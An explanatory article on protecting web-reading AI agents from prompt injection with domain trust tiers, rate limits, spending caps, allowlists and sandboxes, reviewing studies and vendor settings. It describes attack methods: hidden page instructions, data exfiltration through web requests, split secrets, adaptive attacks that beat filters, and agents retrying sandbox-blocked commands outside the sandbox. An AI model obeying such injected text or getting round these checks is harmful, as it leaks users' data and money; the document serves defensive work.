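# Domain trust tiers, rate limits and spending caps for AI agents that act on web content

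## How web-reading agents are attacked and where limits apply

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in a loop. It reads the task, calls a tool such as a browser, a mailbox or a payment service, reads the result, and picks its next call. A web page can contain instructions addressed to the model, and the model may follow them as if they came from its user. Security researchers call this prompt injection. An agent is compromised when it follows an attacker's instructions while keeping its user's access rights. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, ranks prompt injection first in its 2026 list of risks for language-model applications.

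Developers defend agents with filters and hard limits. A filter judges content or proposed actions, and it can be wrong. A hard limit is a rule that ordinary software enforces outside the model, so no text the model reads can switch it off. Hard limits suited to agents that act on web content include trust tiers, rate limits and budgets. Trust tiers give each domain (a site's registered name, such as example.com) a level that determines whether the agent is blocked there, may read, may act, or may act only after the user confirms. Rate limits cap how many requests or actions an agent may make in a given time. Budgets cap how much money or how many tokens it may use. Tokens are the words and parts of words by which AI companies measure and bill model use.

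### One task, step by step

Suppose someone who runs a small office has an agent that can read their mail, search the web and order goods. They ask it to find the invoice for the last printer toner the office bought, check whether another shop sells it for less, and order two.

The program around the model sends it this request and a list of the available tools. The model returns a tool call, a short structured message that specifies a mailbox search for "toner invoice". The model can't run the search itself, so the program runs it, adds the invoice to the text so far and sends everything back. Its next tool calls are for a web search, then three of the pages in the results, and finally an order at the cheapest shop.

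*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) puts this loop in a compact form. Write T for the user's task, C for a tool call and O for the result, or observation, that the call brings back. The model M works out its next call from everything that came before:

C₃ = M(T, (C₁, O₁), (C₂, O₂))

If an attacker wrote part of O₂, the third call may serve the attacker's aim instead of the user's. Later calls may too, because O₂ stays in the list. The attacker only needs to get some text into one result, and doesn't need access to the user's computer. Anyone could do this to the toner agent by emailing the user, putting up a page that turns up in a search for toner, or leaving a review that an honest shop shows next to its prices.

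A web page can contain instructions for AI agents that a person looking at it may not notice. *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) described a fake council page that priced an annual bin collection at £52 and hid six instructions for any AI assistant that read it. The software that converted the page to plain text for the model ignored its styling, so white text on a white background came through as ordinary sentences. The conversion removed two instructions, one in an HTML comment and one in an image description. The other four reached the model, including one to tell the user that the service was free.

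Models are vulnerable to this because they receive instructions and data as a single sequence of tokens, as Chrome for Developers (2026) explains in Google's guidance for browser agent developers. Nothing in that sequence reliably separates the user's words from text written by others.

The damage from a takeover depends on the agent's tools. The toner agent's tools are a dangerous set because they let it reach private data, take in untrusted text and communicate with the outside world, a combination that the programmer Simon Willison named the lethal trifecta. An injected instruction could make the agent find a password in the mailbox and email it out (exfiltration), or buy from a shop that the attacker runs. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, McKerchar's article for the security firm Sophos, cites a Google study that found 32% more malicious injection attempts on public web pages in February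 2026 than in November 2025, but adds that the best-known cases are still research demonstrations.

### Where the filters sit

Before the model reads a fetched page or an email, a separate screening program removes or flags passages that resemble instructions. The screener in *LivePI* (2026) looks for fixed patterns, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions or reveal secrets. Screening works worst against attacks that look like routine office work. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that reads like a colleague's follow-up to a meeting. Among ordinary chores, it asks the assistant to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance" system. The attack worked in half of the tests. OpenAI compares catching such a message to detecting a lie, often without the context that would expose it.

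Training and prompts work inside the model. Developers train the model on attacks so that it learns to ignore them, and they add standing instructions to treat page text as data. Chrome for Developers describes two ways of marking that text off. The program can wrap it in tags, which adds little overhead, but an attacker who guesses the closing tag can write it into the page so that the text after it appears to be outside the wrapper. The program can also encode the text in Base64, which rewrites it as a string of letters, digits and symbols, so the attacker has no recognisable boundary to forge.

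A list of permitted sites that exists only in the prompt belongs with these filters. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) tested a prompt with a rule that models must refuse any web address outside the list. The rule held in all four direct-attack scenarios. Against an indirect attack, its results were inconsistent and its reliability varied between vendors' models.

In action review, a second model compares each proposed call with the user's request and blocks calls that don't fit. Chrome for Developers calls this model a critic and notes that it typically doesn't see the untrusted page, so the page can't mislead it as well.

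### Where the hard limits sit

A hard limit checks something that software can look up or count. Before the toner agent fetches a page, the program looks up the domain and refuses the fetch if the site is in the blocked tier. Before the agent does anything beyond reading, such as filling in a form or placing an order, the program checks again and requires a higher tier. The office might let its agent read most of the web but buy from only three shops. The rule layer in *LivePI* allows each tool call, sends it to a human, or blocks it.

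The request counter then adds up fetches, messages and orders, and refuses the next one once the total reaches the cap. The program also compares the tokens the model has used with its token budget and stops the loop when they run out. Chrome for Developers also recommends that the program reject any single result above a set size. The payment service enforces the last limit, a purchase cap of, say, £150 for one order. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who may give refunds. The worker's employer expects some customers to lie, so its payment system limits the refund whatever the worker believes.

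In the toner agent the checks come in this order:

| Moment in the loop | Filter | Hard limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model runs | None | Token budget |
| The model picks a call | Training and prompts | None |
| Before a fetch | Action review | Site check for reading, request counter |
| A result arrives | Screening | Size limit |
| Before a form, message or order | Action review | Site check for acting, request counter |
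| Before payment | Action review | Purchase cap |

User confirmation doesn't fit neatly into either column, because software can guarantee that the question appears but a person answers it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them.

### Chance of a takeover, size of the damage

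The same article by Anthropic divides an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Filters reduce the likelihood. If they miss one attack in a hundred, an attacker who makes n independent attempts gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 63% after a hundred attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failures and defenders sometimes notice the attempts, but trying again takes very little effort. In its September 2026 safety report for the model Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic notes that an attacker can send one malicious email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises them. Anthropic's combined filters stopped every attack in 110 browser scenarios, but a stronger attacker with 200 tries at each coding task got past the screening at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios.

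*SPIDES* (2026), a paper on browser agents, says that most defences against prompt injection in practical use are probabilistic in this way. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that OpenAI has admitted the problem may never be fully solved.

Hard limits reduce the damage a compromised agent can do. If an agent that buys toner has a £150 cap on purchases, it can lose at most £150 on an order, whatever text took it over. Hard limits also work when a filter has nothing to detect. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic sent an employee a ready-made prompt that looked like a routine task but included steps telling the company's coding agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and post them to an outside address. The employee ran it, and in 25 repetitions the agent sent the credentials out 24 times. Because the user had typed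 the request, a classifier had no mismatch to detect, and Anthropic concluded that only limits on network and file access would have worked.

Each limit restricts only what it measures. A purchase cap doesn't protect the mailbox, and a per-session cap lets an attacker who succeeds in ten sessions spend ten times as much. Some limits also make a takeover less likely. A site check that keeps the agent off unknown pages stops the model from reading their text, and a size limit on results leaves an attacker less room for instructions.

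### How filters and hard limits affect each other

A site's trust tier is a poor reason to screen its pages less strictly, even though screening takes time and money, because the tier describes the site's owner and often someone else wrote the text. In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (January 2026), the security firm Trail of Bits describes its attacks on several browser agents, including one that took over an agent through a direct message on Instagram. The firm warns that any site showing other users' content, including Wikipedia, can carry the same attack. Anthropic likewise warns that a connector, an add-on that links an agent to a service such as a code-hosting site, can pass every security check and still deliver a poisoned document. It advises screening results from trusted tools as rigorously as web pages. Tiers can safely add screening for unknown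 sites, but using them to skip screening for familiar sites gives attackers a reason to write on those sites.

When the filter raises an alarm, the program can restrict the agent for the rest of the session, for instance by letting it keep reading but blocking all messages and orders. Trail of Bits proposed a stricter rule that applies without an alarm. Its program keeps a list of the sites whose content has entered the conversation. The agent may make requests freely while the list is empty. With one site on the list, it may contact only that site, and with two or more it may contact none, because nobody can tell which site influenced the model. Under this rule, the toner agent could not search the web after reading the invoice in the user's webmail. Waiting for an alarm avoids this restriction in ordinary sessions, but it leaves the agent unrestricted if the filter misses an attack. A false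 alarm could also stop the toner order, for instance if the agent read an article about prompt injection that quoted an example.

Lowering an agent's permissions for the rest of the session may not be enough either. Some agents keep notes between sessions, and McKerchar points out that an instruction that gets into those notes loads again every time the agent starts. A program that lowers permissions after an alarm should therefore also block writes to memory.

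OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* recommends rate limits because they reduce the number of harmful actions an agent can take in a given time, which gives monitoring more chance to find them before the damage becomes serious. If the mail tool allows six messages an hour and someone stops the agent after twenty minutes, it has sent two messages. An agent sending one a second would have sent 1,200. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a review by a security consultancy, found that OWASP's remedies for agents with too much power changed little in the newer edition.

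The argument doesn't hold when monitoring can't recognise the problem, or when harm doesn't grow with the number of actions. Anthropic warns that once an injected instruction has made an agent send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. A single message can carry a whole month's mail, which is why McKerchar also suggests alerts on large uploads.

Filters use part of the token budget. According to Chrome for Developers, Base64 encoding adds about 33% more tokens, so a page of 6,000 tokens grows to about 8,000. The program sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, so over ten further steps the extra 2,000 tokens add up to 20,000, before any discount for repeated text. A model that reviews every action also uses tokens, although Anthropic notes that a small, fast model can do the screening. A budget set before the filters were added may run out halfway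 through a legitimate task. The program then has to stop the agent, because dropping the filters to save tokens would let an attacker disable them with a long enough page. Chrome for Developers lists alerts for sudden budget exhaustion among the ways to spot an attack in progress.

### Harms that these limits miss

Some attacks only need an agent to read one permitted page and give its user a wrong answer, which keeps it far below its rate limits and spending caps. Trail of Bits got browser agents to say that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon and to recommend a company that doesn't exist, using only text that the agents read in a shared document or a PDF. Saxton's instruction to call the £52 service free is another example.

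Filters may catch such a page if it contains an instruction, but a page that only gives false information has no instruction to detect. If a comparison site lists made-up prices, the toner agent can work as intended and still pass them on, and the user may act on them.

The limits also allow any harmful action that fits inside them. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that the security firm Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into cryptocurrency payments. A payment below the cap would go through. A misled agent can order the wrong toner from an approved shop for £140. *SPIDES* describes the general gap in one existing defence, which checks whether a request is allowed but doesn't track whether untrusted text influenced it. Deleting one important email would stay within the caps too. For an assistant that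 only summarises mail, OWASP recommends a read-only mail tool.

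## An experiment comparing warnings to the model with network blocks

A developer can tell an agent in its prompt not to obey web pages, or can use software to block the requests that a page might provoke. *Silent Egress* (2026), by Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay, tests both defenses against the same attack. "Egress" is the networking term for traffic that leaves a system.

### The set-up

The researchers ran an agent locally on qwen2.5:7b, a freely downloadable model with about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The user always asked for a summary of a page. Before the model started, the program fetched the page and copied up to 500 characters each of its title, description, body text and link text into the model's input. The researchers had also put private data in the input, such as an API key (a password that one program uses to log in to another). One of the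 copied fields contained an instruction to send the private data to the attacker's server in a web request. If the instruction was in the description, the user might never have seen it, since browsers don't normally display that field.

The experiment varied which of the four fields held the instruction, whether the link led straight to the hostile page or through redirects, and whether the agent had to send the secret whole or in four pieces. It ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs, and a server recorded every request that reached the attacker.

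### What left the agent

The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 attack runs (88.1%) and in none of the 120 control runs with harmless pages. Redirects made almost no difference, but attacks that split the secret across four requests reached the server less often (185 of 240) than those that needed only one (238 of 240). In 95% of the successful attacks, the user received an ordinary answer with no sign of the leak, so a check on the agent's final answer would have missed nearly all of them.

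A rate limit can't stop an attack that needs only one request. If an attack sends a secret in four pieces, one per request, a cap of three requests would block only the last piece. Lan and colleagues recommend per-session limits but did not test any.

One of the paper's tables contains an error. It reports Leak@k, the share of runs in which any part of the secret appears among the first k requests, so Leak@3 can never be lower than Leak@1. For split secrets, however, the table gives 26.3% for Leak@1 and 15.8% for Leak@3. The 15.8% is probably the mistake, because the 26.3% matches the paper's more detailed results. Even the 26.3% is hard to explain, since a single fragment counts as a leak and 77% of these runs reached the server. Either most first requests carried no part of the secret, or the measuring program failed to recognise the fragments. The paper's claim that splitting reduces leakage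 per request by 73% therefore rests on weak data. The 88.1% figure is more reliable because it counts only requests that arrived. It measures contact with the attacker's server rather than confirmed theft, but for unsplit secrets the two are nearly the same, since 96.7% of first requests carried the data.

### Warnings, filters and an allowlist

To compare defences, the researchers took one of the attacks that had always worked (an instruction in the body text, a direct link and a single request) and ran it 30 times against each. Data leaves only if the model tries to send it and the request gets through:

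P(data leaves) = P(model tries) × P(request gets through, given that the model tries)

| Defence | Model tried to send | Data left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Web text marked off with tags | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and tags | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| Block on suspicious-looking addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Keyword check on outgoing requests | 23.3% | 0% |
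| Randomness check on outgoing requests | 0% | 0% |
| All of the above | 0% | 0% |

The system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model, included a warning never to follow instructions from web content. The model still followed them in 20 of 30 runs. Adding the tags reduced this to 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Prompt defences can only lower the first factor in the formula, and here they didn't lower it much.

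The allowlist left the first factor at 100% and set the second to zero. When the model proposed a request, the program took the domain from the address, looked for an exact match in a list of four domains, found none, and refused the request. The lookup uses only the address and the list, and the page's text can't change the list, though it can change what the model tries to do.

Zero leaks in 30 runs would normally be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%. That uncertainty matters for a warning, which works only with some probability that may shift with the attacker's wording. A network block is a lookup, so the runs mainly confirm that its code works.

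The other zeros in the table are less trustworthy. The block on suspicious addresses refused any address containing a word from a list, and the laboratory attacker's address contained one. A real attacker would avoid such words. For the randomness check, the authors suggest that the model avoided sending random-looking values while the check was on. But as they specify it, the check is a rule applied to outgoing requests, and the model cannot know it exists. Something else must have changed between the runs, or the count of attempts left some out. The rule blocks values whose Shannon entropy exceeds 4.0 bits per character. Entropy is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each distinct character's share of the string. The sample key that the paper prints to illustrate splitting scores about 3.85, so the rule would have let it through.

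### How far the allowlist result carries

The researchers chose an attacker's domain that was not on the list, so the test shows only that the lookup blocks unlisted addresses. It doesn't cover listed sites that pass data on. The researchers mention hacked legitimate sites and trusted sites that redirect visitors elsewhere. Salesforce once had an expired domain among its trusted ones.

The task also didn't show how much an allowlist can restrict an agent. The program fetched the page before the model proposed anything, so a list of four domains didn't interfere. An agent that has to find pages itself would be nearly useless with such a list. The toner agent, for instance, could not compare prices at a shop that nobody had listed in advance. The defence comparison measured leaks, but not how much ordinary work each defence would block.

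Other choices favoured the attacker, because the secret was already in the model's input and the system prompt was minimal. But the attacks were simple and nobody revised them after a failure, so the authors regard their success rates as a lower bound. They also argue that larger models may be more exposed because they follow instructions better. Newer models were less exposed in *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), where one fixed attack against undefended agents succeeded in 58.6% of cases with GPT-4o-mini, 6.9% with the newer GPT-5.4-mini and 0.3% with Claude Haiku 4.5. The 88.1% is therefore a poor guide to current agents, and a warning would probably look much more effective on a stronger model, though the allowlist would still block every unlisted address.

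### Trust tiers written into a prompt

A more elaborate warning ranks sources by how far the model should trust them. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Amazon, tests this in an appendix. Its attackers make false claims that affect a decision the agent already has to make, rather than giving it a new task. In one case, a buyer disputing an order submits evidence claiming a refund of $1,074.99, but the order record allows $899.99. The benchmark has 90 cases in office work, software projects and an online marketplace. Each of five models faced 1,433 attacks under each defence.

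The generic version of the prompt ranks system configuration first, the user's instructions second, and whatever the tools return third. A second version adds a ranking of sources for each setting. In the marketplace, for instance, the platform's policies outrank anything a buyer or seller writes.

With no defence, attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time on average. The generic tiers reduced this to 12.8% and the specific ones to 8.9%. The effect depended heavily on the model. With the specific tiers, the rate fell from 11.1% to 2.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but only from 23.2% to 17.1% for DeepSeek V3.1. The agents completed over 99% of ordinary tasks with either version, compared with 95.3% without the tiers.

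The authors warn that these results may overstate how well such prompts work elsewhere, because they built every case around which source has authority over a decision, and the prompt tells the model how to determine that. A prompt written for the open web can't name the authoritative source for every decision in advance. The generic version names no sources and only tells the model that tool results differ in authority and to consider where each came from, so the model has to judge whether a bank's page outranks an anonymous forum post.

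Software can enforce a similar ranking. CaMeL, a research system that the benchmark also tested, records where each value came from and refuses a call if a critical value, such as a recipient or an amount, comes from an untrusted field. Attacks against it succeeded 1.3% of the time, but agents using it completed only 13.3% of ordinary tasks. In many jobs, the amount to pay or the person to write to appears only in a document that someone else wrote, so a strict rule about origins blocks legitimate calls as well as attacks.

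Enforcement in software also fails if it checks the wrong thing. Progent, another research system, checks each tool call against a policy that lists the permitted tools and their allowed values. A language model writes the policy from the user's request, and ordinary code applies it. In the Amazon benchmark, attacks still succeeded 15.4% of the time, more often than with either version of the prompt. The inflated refund uses the same tool as the correct one, so the policy had little basis for refusing it. In a closer analysis of two of the models, Progent blocked only 8 of 116 harmful calls. A domain allowlist wouldn't have helped either, because the money moves through the platform's own refund tool. A rule that refuses any refund above the amount in the order record would have stopped this attack, because it checks the value that the attacker changed.

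### What happens when the attacker adapts

All the attacks so far were fixed in advance. An adaptive attacker learns from each failure and tries again. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested adaptive attacks on 12 published defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the 12. The attack programs propose a text, score the result, keep the best attempts and revise them. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

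Prompt defences weakened the most. One marks off outside text, as the eBay researchers' tags did, and another repeats the user's request after it. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four filters let through more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. Another defence reruns the agent with a different task and looks for tool calls that appear both times. It failed 76% of the time, and 95% once the attacker knew how it worked. The contestants beat every challenge they were set.

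That attacker had advantages that few real ones have. The search program received the filters' confidence scores and had no limit on computing power. Some of the 12 defences also target jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker, rather than prompt injection. The researchers still recommend filters because they can catch crude attacks using little computing power. None of the 12 defences is a hard limit on what the agent may do.

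Ma and colleagues tested filters and outside defences against the same, weaker attacker. It learns only whether each attempt worked, and a language model rewrites the text six times. The table shows their results for agents running GPT-4o-mini:

| Defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
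| DataFilter (filter) | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| DRIFT (planned calls and a model as judge) | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| Progent (policy on tool calls) | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| ROPE (checks the origin of values) | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL (checks the origin of values) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

Where the adaptive figure is lower, this is partly because the test required every adaptive text to be new. A real attacker would use whichever text worked best, so the higher number in each row is the better guide.

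Filters' effectiveness fell the most. One attack that got past PIGuard used a page that looked like a bill with changed payment details and had no sentence that read as an instruction. PIGuard was easier to get past when the user's request was vague. The adaptive attack succeeded against it in 17.3% of cases where the user had specified the whole task, and in 54.2% of cases where the user had told the agent to do whatever a document said.

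Rewording had little effect on Progent, ROPE and CaMeL, because it doesn't change which tools a policy permits or where a value came from. The failure rate more than doubled for DRIFT, which uses a model at run time to judge whether instructions conflict with the user's task. The software defences can also reduce usefulness far more than the table suggests. On a second, more open-ended set of tasks, GPT-4o-mini completed 6.7% with Progent and 46.7% with no defence.

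Progent's policy is a possible weak point because a model writes it and updates it as the agent works. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested an attack on the policy in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. They used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the same model as in the eBay study. Attack success averaged 25.8% with no defence, 4.2% with Progent and 2.6% when the attack also tried to make the policy model loosen the policy. In a third of the test settings, the agent ignored the attacks even without a defence. Excluding those settings, the averages are about 39%, 6% and 4%.

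The authors caution that they tested only one handwritten attack on one small model, and they suspect that disguising the request as harmless also made the agent less likely to act on it. With the defence, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent made about 15 times as many model calls, which would use up a token budget quickly.

The quality of the rules matters as much as where they run. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, tested four sets of rules against 33 variants of harmful tool calls. A bare list of permitted tools admitted 27. Simple checks on the details of a call, such as its recipient or web address, admitted 18, more careful checks admitted 6, and rules tied to the user's specific task admitted 1. The simple and careful checks performed the same until an attacker began varying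 those details. A domain allowlist that matches addresses loosely may therefore accept a look-alike. The eBay researchers required an exact match.

In tests with real models and fixed attacks, the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model proposed the attacker's call in 84% of 156 attacks, and the task-specific rules let 12 of the 156 through. The paper's results for adaptive attacks are weaker evidence because they come from a simulation that assumes filters become less effective with repeated attempts. The authors report that one of their real-model results contradicts this assumption.

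*INFUSE* (2026) tested defences outside the model on agents that write free-form commands for a computer's command line instead of filling in structured tool calls. The researchers adapted Progent and a CaMeL-style system to break each command into parts and check them, and tested both on five models. Neither gave a measurable security gain, and the only added defence that did was inside the model. The researchers limit this conclusion to their own adaptations. Checking commands is difficult because software has to work out what a command will do before it can apply a rule. When the harm consists of sending data out, a network block is easier to apply because the connection has a destination that software can look up, however the agent phrases the command.

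## Network access levels and fetch limits in Claude and Codex

Anthropic and OpenAI build network blocks of this kind into their coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. While writing and running programs, these agents read web pages, bug reports and the documentation for other people's software, any of which can contain an injected instruction. Both agents can run in the cloud, on a machine the vendor provides, or locally on the user's computer, and the limits differ between cloud and local use.

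### Cloud sessions

Each cloud session of Claude Code runs in an environment, a saved group of settings that includes a network access level. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* lists four levels. The None level gives the session no network access of its own. Trusted, the default, allows a preset list of domains, Full allows any domain, and Custom allows the domains the operator lists, with or without the preset ones.

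The preset has about 200 entries, nearly all for programmers: code-hosting sites such as GitHub, software package registries, Linux distributions, and the cloud platforms of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Anyone can publish on some of these sites, so an attacker could use them to send out stolen data. At this level the toner agent could install software but couldn't visit any online shops.

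The access level doesn't cover all traffic. Connectors run through Anthropic's servers, so an agent with a mail connector can send mail without having a mail server on its list. GitHub operations go through a separate proxy, which relays and checks traffic. The proxy lets the agent upload code only to the branch it is working on, and it keeps the user's real GitHub credentials off the session's machine.

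Codex has a stricter default. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes two phases. First, a setup script with full internet access installs what the task needs. Then the agent runs without internet access unless the operator has turned it on for that environment. OpenAI removes the environment's stored secrets before the agent starts, so a compromised agent can't find them there.

An operator who turns on network access chooses one of three settings. "None" here means an empty list that the operator fills in, "Common dependencies" is a preset of about 70 domains much like Anthropic's, and "All" is unrestricted. *Configuring Codex Securely Across Every Platform and Use Case* (2026), by the security firm PromptArmor, rates these choices as medium, high and critical risk, respectively. Even the empty list gets a medium rating because the operator may add a domain that attackers can use.

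Codex can also restrict the agent to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the web requests that ask a server for something, and block those that submit something, such as POST. In OpenAI's example of an attack this would stop, a bug report contains a command that posts the latest change in the user's code to an outside server, and Codex runs it. But a GET request can carry data too, since the agent can write a secret into the address it asks for. The setting is therefore better at stopping an agent from acting on sites than at stopping leaks, and preventing leaks still depends on the domain list. It also applies to the whole environment, so an operator can't use it to let the toner agent read every shop but order from only one. Anthropic's four levels control only destinations.

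### On the user's own machine

On a local machine, either the agent program or the operating system can enforce a domain rule. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that the agent program can inspect a command before it starts, but can't monitor other programs that the command launches. Attackers use this to reach a forbidden tool through a permitted one. The operating system can confine every program the agent starts, directly or indirectly, to a sandbox with limited access to files and the network.

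Local Codex uses such a sandbox, with the network off by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The domain rules are in Codex's configuration file, under the network proxy, which is also off by default. An operator who turns on the network but not the proxy gives the agent's commands unrestricted access. With the proxy on, commands can reach only the domains that the operator allows, and deny rules override allow rules. *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a "limited" mode that permits only the three read-only request types.

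OpenAI notes that the domain check is vulnerable to an attack called DNS rebinding. The owner of a domain name can change the numerical address it points to, so an attacker can point the name to a harmless public address during the check and to a machine on the user's private network a moment later. Codex checks the address before allowing the name, which reduces the risk but does not remove it.

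Claude Code's local sandbox is off by default. Once the user turns it on, commands can reach only domains that the operator has listed in the settings or that the user approves when a command first needs them. NVIDIA recommends fresh approval for every action that would break the isolation, though it warns that frequent prompts train people to approve without looking. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes a proxy outside the sandbox that checks the name of the requested site but doesn't decrypt the traffic, so it can't distinguish downloads from uploads.

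The sandbox covers shell commands (text commands that an agent gives the computer) and the programs they start. Claude Code's built-in tool for fetching web pages runs outside the sandbox, so the sandbox's list of allowed domains doesn't apply to it. The tool follows separate permission rules, which the agent program checks. An operator who lists allowed domains for the sandbox but writes no rule for the fetch tool has therefore limited only one of the agent's two routes to the web.

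When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may retry it outside the sandbox. Depending on the mode, the user, a classifier or nobody reviews the retry, and any rule that already approves the command also approves the retry. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. Settings can turn off both fallbacks, and a company can enforce those settings for its staff.

| Version | Network by default | Location of the domain list | Enforcement | Read-only requests |
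|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, cloud | Preset list | Environment settings | Vendor's network | No setting |
| Codex, cloud | Off after setup | Environment settings | Vendor's network | Optional |
| Claude Code, local | No sandbox, permission rules only | Settings file | Operating system and proxy for commands, agent program for web fetch | Only with a custom proxy |
| Codex, local | Off | Configuration file | Operating system and proxy | "Limited" mode |

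### Search and fetch settings in Anthropic's API

Developers who build their own agents on Claude can use Anthropic's web search and web fetch tools, which run on Anthropic's servers. The developer sets the limits on these tools in the API request, so a web page can't change them.

The developer can give a list of allowed domains or a list of blocked ones, but not both. Under the matching rules in Anthropic's *Server tools*, an entry for example.com also covers its subdomains, such as docs.example.com. A web search entry can name a section of a site, such as example.com/blog, but a web fetch entry that does so never matches anything. Using such an entry to block only a site's forum therefore leaves the forum open, and using one to allow only its blog leaves the blog blocked.

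The `max_uses` setting caps the searches or fetches in a single turn, which is the agent's work on one user message. Failed attempts count, and once the agent passes the cap it gets an error. Anthropic's *Web search tool* estimates that a question about a single fact takes one to three searches and a comparison can take ten or more, so a low cap is more likely to cut off the toner agent's price check than a simple lookup. Web fetch has no cap unless the developer sets one. Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted agent service, turns both tools on by default and doesn't offer `max_uses`.

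The cap also doesn't always limit total fetches in a long turn. Such a turn can span several API requests, and fetches that Claude makes from its own code in one request don't count towards the cap in the next. Newer versions of the tools make their calls from code by default. A developer who needs a firm total has to count fetches in separate software.

The `max_content_tokens` setting cuts off fetched text at roughly the size the developer chooses, which limits both the cost and how much text an attacker can include. It does not apply to PDFs. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* puts a typical research paper PDF at about 125,000 tokens, compared with 2,500 for an average web page.

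Web fetch also refuses any address that hasn't appeared in the conversation, whether in a user's message, in a result from one of the developer's own tools, or in an earlier search or fetch. This blocks a common form of data theft, in which an attacker tells the model to add private information to the end of the attacker's address and open it, because the resulting address is new to the conversation. Willison (2025), in *Claude API*, judged this the most protective of the tool's rules but noted that many applications paste untrusted text into the user's message, so every address in that text passes this check.

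A tool that runs code creates a similar risk. If an injected instruction makes Claude write a program that prints an address with a secret in it, the address appears in a tool result, and web fetch will open it. Anthropic's *網頁擷取工具* (the Chinese edition of the web fetch page), the newest version of the documentation, describes a setting that excludes such results and a check that refuses addresses that seem to contain a password or key, unless the developer or user supplied it. The check only covers text that resembles a password or key, so it wouldn't catch a sentence from a private email. Addresses can't exceed 250 characters, which limits how much one request can carry. Anthropic warns that some risk remains when web fetch handles untrusted text alongside sensitive data.

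The closest equivalent in OpenAI's local Codex is a setting that controls where pages come from. By default, Codex searches a cache of web results maintained by OpenAI instead of opening live pages. The operator can switch to live pages or turn search off. The cache makes it harder for an attacker to put up a page for a particular victim, but OpenAI advises treating its results as untrusted too. Codex switches to live results by default when a user gives it full access, the setting in which an injected instruction can do the most harm. Developers who run agents on their own machines through OpenAI's platform have to build the block themselves, and OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends allowing outbound traffic only to approved destinations.

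### What a page cap does for an imperfect filter

A cap on fetches also partly compensates for filter errors. It limits n in the earlier formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is now the chance that a hostile page gets past the filter and takes over the agent. The table gives the chance of at least one takeover.

| Hostile pages read | p = 1% | p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
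| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |

Cutting the cap from 100 pages to 10 reduces the risk about as much as making the filter ten times better. Lowering the cap is much easier for a developer, but it reduces the agent's usefulness more, because research tasks need many pages. If one page in a hundred is hostile, an agent with the 1% filter that reads 100 pages faces a risk of about 1%, compared with 63% if every page is hostile. An attacker can raise the share of hostile pages by flooding the search results for a particular topic.

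The formula treats attempts as independent, which overstates the risk when an attacker repeats the same text. If a filter misses 1% of attack texts and always classifies the same text the same way, a hundred copies of one text have a 1% chance of getting through, because the filter catches all of them or none. With a hundred different texts, the chance that at least one gets through is closer to 63%. Pages also accumulate in the model's input during a session, so one page can make an attack in a later page more likely to succeed.

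Anthropic's cap resets with each user message, so a cap of ten allows a hundred pages over ten messages. It also doesn't limit the total across users. If a thousand people's agents each read ten hostile pages, the filter that misses 1% of attacks would let at least one through to about 96 of them.

### What NVIDIA's red team found

NVIDIA's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, spent six months testing AI agents, from simple coding tools to assistants that run all the time. *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that the agents the team could exploit usually had the same gaps. They answered people who shouldn't have had access, their tools could run any code, their outgoing connections were unrestricted, and they held passwords and keys in readable form.

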